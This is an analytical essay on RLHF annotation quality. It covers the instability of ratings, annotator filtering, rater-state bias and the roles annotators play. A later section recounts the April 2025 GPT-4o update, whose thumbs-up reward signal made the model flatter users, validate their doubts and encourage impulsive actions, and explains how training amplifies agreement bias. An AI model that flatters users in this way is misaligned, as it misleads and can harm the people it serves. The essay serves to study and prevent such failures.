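The 2.3% understates the role of background in one respect, because most of the variance comes from differences between prompts, which annotators' traits could not explain. A fairer measure would be the share of the differences between annotators that their traits explain. But even 2.3% may be mostly chance. The model for annotator traits started with 13 traits, and 13 random traits would be expected to explain about 13% of the differences between 100 people's average ratings. If those differences make up a sixth of the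 total variance, random traits would explain about 2% of the total. The reported significance levels are also too optimistic, because the model allowed for differences between prompts but not for each person contributing 150 ratings.

Homan and colleagues' background variables explained far more, about 28%, but only together with the round of data collection, which had the largest effect.

Individuals differ in ways that their background doesn't capture. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted harm ratings significantly better after being adapted to each person's judgements. Recruiting a balanced mix of ages and ethnicities is worthwhile for giving each group a voice, but it doesn't guarantee a full range of opinions. A developer who wants to know what a particular person thinks should ask for some of that person's ratings instead of guessing from demographics.

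### Ratings without a settled view

Predicting a person's ratings only makes sense if that person would give roughly the same ratings again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that this always holds. They start from a 1964 finding in opinion research that when people were asked about several political issues months apart, their answers were only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types.

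| Type | What the annotator does | Warning sign or test | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a view | Ratings of the same item change over time | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Ratings change with wording that leaves the meaning the same | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
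| Measurement artefact | Misreads the task or the scale | Ratings depend on order or make no sense for the content | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view | Ratings stay stable across times, wordings and orders | Use for training |

Another test checks whether someone takes a consistent position on different items about the same value. None of these tests detects when annotators understand the question differently. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will look consistent. Interviews or comparisons between groups can reveal such differences.

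### The same answer rated twice

Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM to test whether ratings were stable over time. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice, and in 136 of these (20%) the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They then kept only the cases with an identical prompt, answer and model. This left 44, with an average difference of 35 points.

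One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

These proportions reflect the classification as much as the annotators. The researchers called a case a non-attitude if they could think of no plausible preference about the content, so all 18 greetings and similar exchanges fell into that class. Nobody can tell from two scores whether someone had no opinion about a greeting or moved the slider carelessly. The researchers also matched the prompt and answer but, as far as their description shows, not the earlier conversation, and a reply to "thank you" might deserve a lower score after bad advice than after good advice.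 Because they selected the 44 cases for their large differences, the proportions do not show how common each type is among all ratings.

The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% above. An appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. This much larger set probably includes different models' answers to the same prompt, which people ought to score differently, so the 20% figure is safer to use.

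### The same request in other words

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues used it to test how sensitive ratings were to wording. They found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 comparisons between two ratings by the same person. They judged the two prompts to be equally harmful in three of the pairs. For these pairs, the two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, for example because it asked for more graphic animal cruelty. Annotators rated the worse prompt at least 16 points less harmful in 8% of those comparisons.

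In the most extreme case, one annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. On average, people gave the first version 80 and the second 65. This shared shift suggests that the wording changed what many people understood. The first version mentions "ignoring alarms", which is easier for a layperson to recognise as dangerous than the second version's "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, the averages were almost identical (48 and 49), but 22% of people gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, which looks more like inconsistency within individual raters.

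The paper's figure of 36% inconsistent pairs for PluriHarms is too high because it counts every difference of at least 15 points, including those in the four pairs that were supposed to differ. According to the appendix, about 106 of the 240 comparisons counted as inconsistent differed in the direction the researchers expected.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half to test whether inconsistency affects the final labels. The less consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average. Removing these people reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, with a rating above 50 counted as a vote for "harmful".

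The paper does not say what that figure is a percentage of. The appendix describes simulated panels of five annotators. The majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 prompts when they came only from the less consistent half. These counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be the origin of the published figure. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators changes about one label in nine, rather than almost one in five. Similarly, if two equal halves differ by 13.2 points, removing one of them moves the overall average by only 6.6 points.

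The way the researchers measured consistency is a bigger problem. They did not use repeated answers. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance of that person's ratings in random groups of prompts

A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme does not help predict the person's ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe prompts. Someone who rates a harmless question about child safety at 10 and a request for grooming advice at 95 has high variance within the theme, while someone who rates everything that mentions children at 90 has low variance. The measure can therefore rank a person who judges severity carefully as less consistent than one who reacts only to the topic. This might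 also explain why the "consistent" half gave higher ratings.

### Views that depend on context

Even with a better measure, filtering could remove real opinions. Someone may prefer a cautious answer when thinking about children and a frank one when thinking about adults, and so rate the same answer differently at different times. On this view, a person who chooses answer A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and a reward model should learn that weak preference.

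Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, and recommend asking better questions in those cases instead of excluding the ratings. They reply that the argument does not cover people with no view, who have no weak preference for the model to learn, or people swayed by irrelevant wording, whose ratings would train it on the wrong signal. They acknowledge that strict filters can discard valid ratings, and suggest giving unstable ratings less weight as a milder option. No one has tested whether either approach produces a better reward model.

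The reply is sound in principle, but the proposed tests may be too weak to apply it. A person who chooses A 75% of the time will give the same answer twice in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of repeats, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. With 20 repeats, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the test often could not tell these two people apart. The test would identify people with very firm views, and filtering on it would favour them.

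Repeats are still cheap enough to be worth collecting. In the researchers' example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Pooling the repeats over many annotators would show which kinds of question produce stable answers, even if they reveal little about each person. Screening annotators by demographic or psychological traits would not be a substitute, since these traits explained almost none of the differences in the inconsistency measure.

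### A shift that affects everyone at once

Unstable ratings do less damage if the changes average out across annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider how annotators might instead shift in the same direction. Those who spend weeks reading about abuse or suicide might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort, and so might colleagues with the same workload. This shift would differ from the order and fatigue effects in hate-speech labelling mainly by lasting longer and affecting a whole workforce.

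Suppose 20% of ratings come from people in such a state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting answer. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, because 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions does not remove the shift. Shared conditions also make the ratings less informative. With 1,000 annotators in teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within teams, the effective number of independent annotators is

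1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) = 48

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the shift or the correlation among people who rate chatbots. The evidence that such work causes distress comes mainly from content moderation.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit based on five predictions:

1. Annotators' preference for unconditional comfort grows with their exposure to distressing material.
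2. In the trained models, the comforting style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
3. Models trained with different groups of annotators, under different working conditions, differ most on distressing prompts.
4. Affected models offer much more validation than practical redirection.
5. When a prompt falls between emotional support and a safety refusal, affected models lean towards support.

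Only the first prediction concerns annotators directly, and testing it requires companies' internal records. The others concern the style of finished models, which could also result from deliberate design. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of the open model Tülu 3 to check whether the proposed measures of style are reliable. GPT-4o, not people, supplied the preference ratings for that model, so the pilot cannot show whether distress changes human judgement. A direct experiment would randomly assign annotators to distressing or neutral material, then have them all rate the same answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk mention such controlled studies, which would need ethical review.

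### Three reasons to ask people

A developer's reason for asking for ratings determines which ones it should remove and how it should run the rest of the process. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority, so their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree.

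| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check labels | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own labels | Majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Measure agreement between annotators | Majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views | Do not require agreement with designers or each other | Keep the shares of votes |
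| Authority | A random, representative sample | Do not require agreement with designers or each other | Whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority rule |

Published projects differ in the role they assume for raters. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne classes as evidence. Jury learning, which asks the developer to state which groups should decide a case and in what proportion, comes closest to authority.

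The disagreements between the expert and the crowd in DICES can be interpreted in three ways, depending on the annotators' role. If annotators are meant to apply the company's policy, the crowd got 34% of the labels wrong and needs better training. If they are evidence of public opinion, the expert's label is irrelevant and the result is how the crowd's ratings were split. If they have the authority to decide what is safe, the majority's "safe" label should stand even where the expert objects. However, DICES aimed for equal numbers of annotators from several groups, which helps to compare the groups but does not make the sample representative of the population.

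Filtering out people who disagree with the majority makes sense for a question of fact if most annotators are competent, which the methods for estimating reliability in the abstract-labelling study assume. But if annotators' opinions are meant to decide the answer, this filtering cancels the votes of the minority. Checking people against their own earlier answers is easier to defend because it does not penalise unusual opinions. It would still give undecided people less influence, though, and elections do not require voters to prove that their views are stable.

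Mixing roles can defeat the purpose of a project. If a developer wants to know what the community finds harmful but dismisses annotators who disagree with the staff, the ratings will show neither view clearly. Vague instructions have a similar effect. InstructGPT's annotators had to judge whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but were not told clearly whose standard to apply. Coyne also warns that a company could present its own choices as the public's, and so appear less responsible for them.

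Coyne argues that paid annotators could have authority over the company that hires them and writes their questions. The company could bind itself to a panel's decisions, just as a government can set up an independent agency to supervise it. This works only if the company really gives up the power to overrule the panel. Coyne recommends splitting the task and choosing a role for each part. For example, annotators with expertise might check facts, while a representative panel decides how much offensive humour to allow.

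### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer don't fit any of these roles well. Nobody selected them for their knowledge or to represent the public, and nobody tells them whether to judge accuracy, tone or usefulness. In April 2025, OpenAI added these clicks to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI described the effects of its 25 April update in a post of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

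According to the post, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. For example, suppose the main reward model scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once the thumbs signal has more than 60% of the main signal's weight.

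Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave their judgement less weight than its standard tests, which looked good, and a small trial, in which users liked the new version. The company had no specific test for flattery among its launch checks and went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add such tests. The trial could not have caught the problem, because it measured users' approval, which the model was already being trained to increase through the thumbs signal.

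OpenAI's account is an early assessment, and the company did not publish a version of the model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so how much the ratings contributed to the flattery is unknown. The case shows that users' approval in the moment can conflict with what they want on reflection, since many complained about the flattery once they noticed it.

### Flattery in paid annotators' choices

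Replacing users with paid annotators does not remove the problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a 2023 analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. The risk was therefore known before the GPT-4o update.

More recent work by Shapira and colleagues, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also describe, explains mathematically when training makes such a bias worse. To a first approximation, agreement with the user increases if the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its other answers. Even a small bias can have this effect. Suppose annotators prefer agreeing answers by 53 to 47, a reward difference of 0.12, and the starting model agrees with the user 30% of the time. With the penalty constant τ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by exp(0.12/0.1)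 = 3.3, and the chatbot then agrees 59% of the time.

A developer could look for this bias before training by comparing the reward model's scores for pairs of answers that are equally accurate but differ in whether they endorse the user's opinion. It might also help to ask annotators to rate accuracy and tone separately, in line with Coyne's advice to split the task. A more diverse group of annotators would help only if some of them disliked answers that agreed with them.
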